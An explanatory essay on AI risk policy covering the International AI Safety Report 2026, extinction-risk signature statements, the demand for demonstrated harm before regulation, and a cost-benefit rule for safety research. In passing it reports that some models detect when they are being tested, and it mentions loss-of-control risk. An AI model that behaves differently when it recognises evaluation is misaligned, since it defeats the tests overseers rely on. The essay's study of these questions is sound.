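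### What the International AI Safety Report treats as known

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a joint assessment by experts. A team of more than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel, for which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations.

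Citing the report as the agreed view of 100 experts overstates their agreement, because according to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. The report is valuable partly because people who disagree this much had a chance to criticise it.

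Bengio and colleagues separate harms that have already happened from those that may come later, though most risks are partly documented and partly uncertain.

| Risk | Documented | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, fraud and fake intimate images | People use AI for all of these | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
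| Unreliable systems | Invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice | How reliable AI agents are |
| Manipulation | AI-written text can change beliefs as well as human writing in experiments | Whether use outside experiments will become widespread |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop people |
| Jobs | Signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations | How large the effects will become |
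| Loss of control | Early forms of some relevant abilities in laboratory tests | Whether it will happen at all, and when |

This edition deliberately focuses on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, so their absence doesn't mean the writers consider them unimportant.

The evidence dilemma is worst for the risks near the bottom of the table. Bengio and colleagues explain why waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so few outsiders can repeat a company's experiments. Companies also have better internal systems than the public can use. Models change from month to month, while a major law typically takes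 years. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues conclude that managing the risk could require substantial preparation even though nobody knows how likely it is.

The report shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and describes AI agents as reliably failing at longer tasks. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked alone for about 15 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's simulated network. The report's chair, Bengio, and lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, had already written in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and had announced an extra update to the first edition.

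### What a signature can show

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The list of names shows that some serious scientists worry about extinction, but not how likely extinction is. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could all sign the same sentence. Nobody recorded who read the sentence and disagreed, so nobody can work out what share of experts the signers represent.

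A poll at least shows what share of the people asked agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) collects surveys that asked people whether they agreed with the same sentence about AI risk. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The risk was the same for both groups, so the gap must come from who answered, when, and in what setting.

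The Center for AI Safety organised another statement in November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different aims probably signed for different reasons, so the total is hard to interpret even as a measure of opinion.

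The statement's complaints are more useful than its signatures because readers can check them against what Anthropic promised and did. The statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also point out that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The number of signatures doesn't affect whether these complaints are accurate or how important they are.

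### Should harm come first?

Some people have good reasons for wanting to see demonstrated harm before governments restrict AI. The drawbacks of a restriction begin immediately, while its benefit may depend on a danger that never arrives. Forecasts of that danger vary greatly depending on the question and who answers it. And because anyone can imagine a disaster, a government that acted on every plausible story would never run out of reasons to add restrictions.

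Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards this side in *AI as Normal Technology*. They warn that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make matters worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies. They favour measures that make society more resilient whatever happens, and they don't object to acting under uncertainty in general.

Casper and colleagues, however, argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof favours delay. The problem is worse when the companies that would face restrictions also hold much of the evidence. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but outsiders still lack the information.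 Before OpenAI published its figures in October 2025, for example, nobody outside the company could have estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of planning suicide.

If a lack of evidence is always treated as proof that companies are hiding something, no finding could reassure anyone. What outside reviewers learn from access to company data must be able to lower the estimate of risk as well as raise it. METR, which saw unpublished data at Anthropic, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low.

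The two sides agree more on research and disclosure than on restrictions. Requiring demonstrated harm before acting is reasonable for failures that are frequent and recoverable, because a few early cases will reveal them in time, but it is a poor standard for an irreversible catastrophe. More burdensome measures should also require stronger evidence, with studies needing the least, reporting duties more, and bans the most.

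### A rule for deciding

A simple rule makes the sliding standard concrete. Research is worth funding when

probability of harm × size of harm × share that the research would prevent > cost of the research

Suppose an AI-assisted attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the financial threshold in the MIT study. Suppose also that a $10 million research programme would prevent 1% of the expected damage, either by making the attack slightly less likely or by limiting its effects. If the attack were otherwise certain, the programme would save $1 billion. It therefore breaks even if the probability of an attack without the programme is 1% ($10 million / $1 billion).

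Now compare a regulation that would prevent 20% of the damage but cost companies and their customers $5 billion.

| Proposal | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 million | 1% | 1% |
| Regulation | $5 billion | 20% | 25% |

Someone who thinks the attack has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 20% chance should both support the research and oppose the regulation, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about the probability to agree on either decision. Weak evidence is enough when it shows which side of the threshold the probability is on.

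Research can also pay for itself by improving a later decision. Suppose experts think the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The average is 25%, so the regulation would just break even. A study that revealed the true figure would let the government skip the regulation at 1% and adopt it at 49%, where it would prevent $9.8 billion of damage at a cost of $5 billion. The study would have a 50% chance of leading to a net gain of $4.8 billion, so it would be worth up to $2.4 billion even if it prevented no damage directly. Few studies are so conclusive, but one with a one-in-ten chance of settling the question in time would still be worth up to $240 million.

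The least certain number is usually the share of the damage that research would prevent. It must exclude damage that others would prevent anyway, which is how the rule accounts for neglectedness. If an AI company is about to develop the same safeguard to protect its own customers, a funder's programme might prevent 0.01% of the damage instead of 1%. The programme would then break even only if the attack were certain, so no evidence about the danger could make it worth more than it costs.

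A project that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money. A funder with $10 million and 50 worthwhile proposals has to compare them with one another and with work on malaria or pandemics. The project may not be urgent either, because the same research might be cheaper or more effective in three years.

### When the assumed loss is enormous

Some funders care mainly about human extinction, which makes the second number in the rule far larger. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $10 million programme that prevented a millionth of that loss would break even if the probability of extinction were one in 8,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is about 30 times as high, so even people who consider extinction very unlikely could justify the programme.

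Counting people who haven't been born yet removes almost any limit on the spending that can be justified. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, a project that reduces a one-in-a-million danger by a millionth would be worth $100 billion. That project could be a serious laboratory, but it could also be something very unlikely to help, since nobody can prove that its effect would be smaller than a millionth.

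Nobody can also rule out that the postcards, or more serious projects, would make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, may have sped up the whole industry by making chatbots more useful. When the assumed loss is enormous, a tiny chance of making it more likely can cancel a tiny chance of preventing it, and the result depends on guesses that no experiment can check.

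One partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with a smaller loss figure that most people would accept. At $100 billion of damage, the $10 million programme in the first example is worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, whatever anyone thinks about extinction or future generations. This check is too strict for some extinction research, which may do nothing about smaller disasters. Researchers can still make a good case for such a project by explaining how it would reduce the danger and what result would show that it had failed. No such case can be made for the postcard campaign, whose effect on a one-in-a-million danger would be worth ten cents at a loss of $100 billion.
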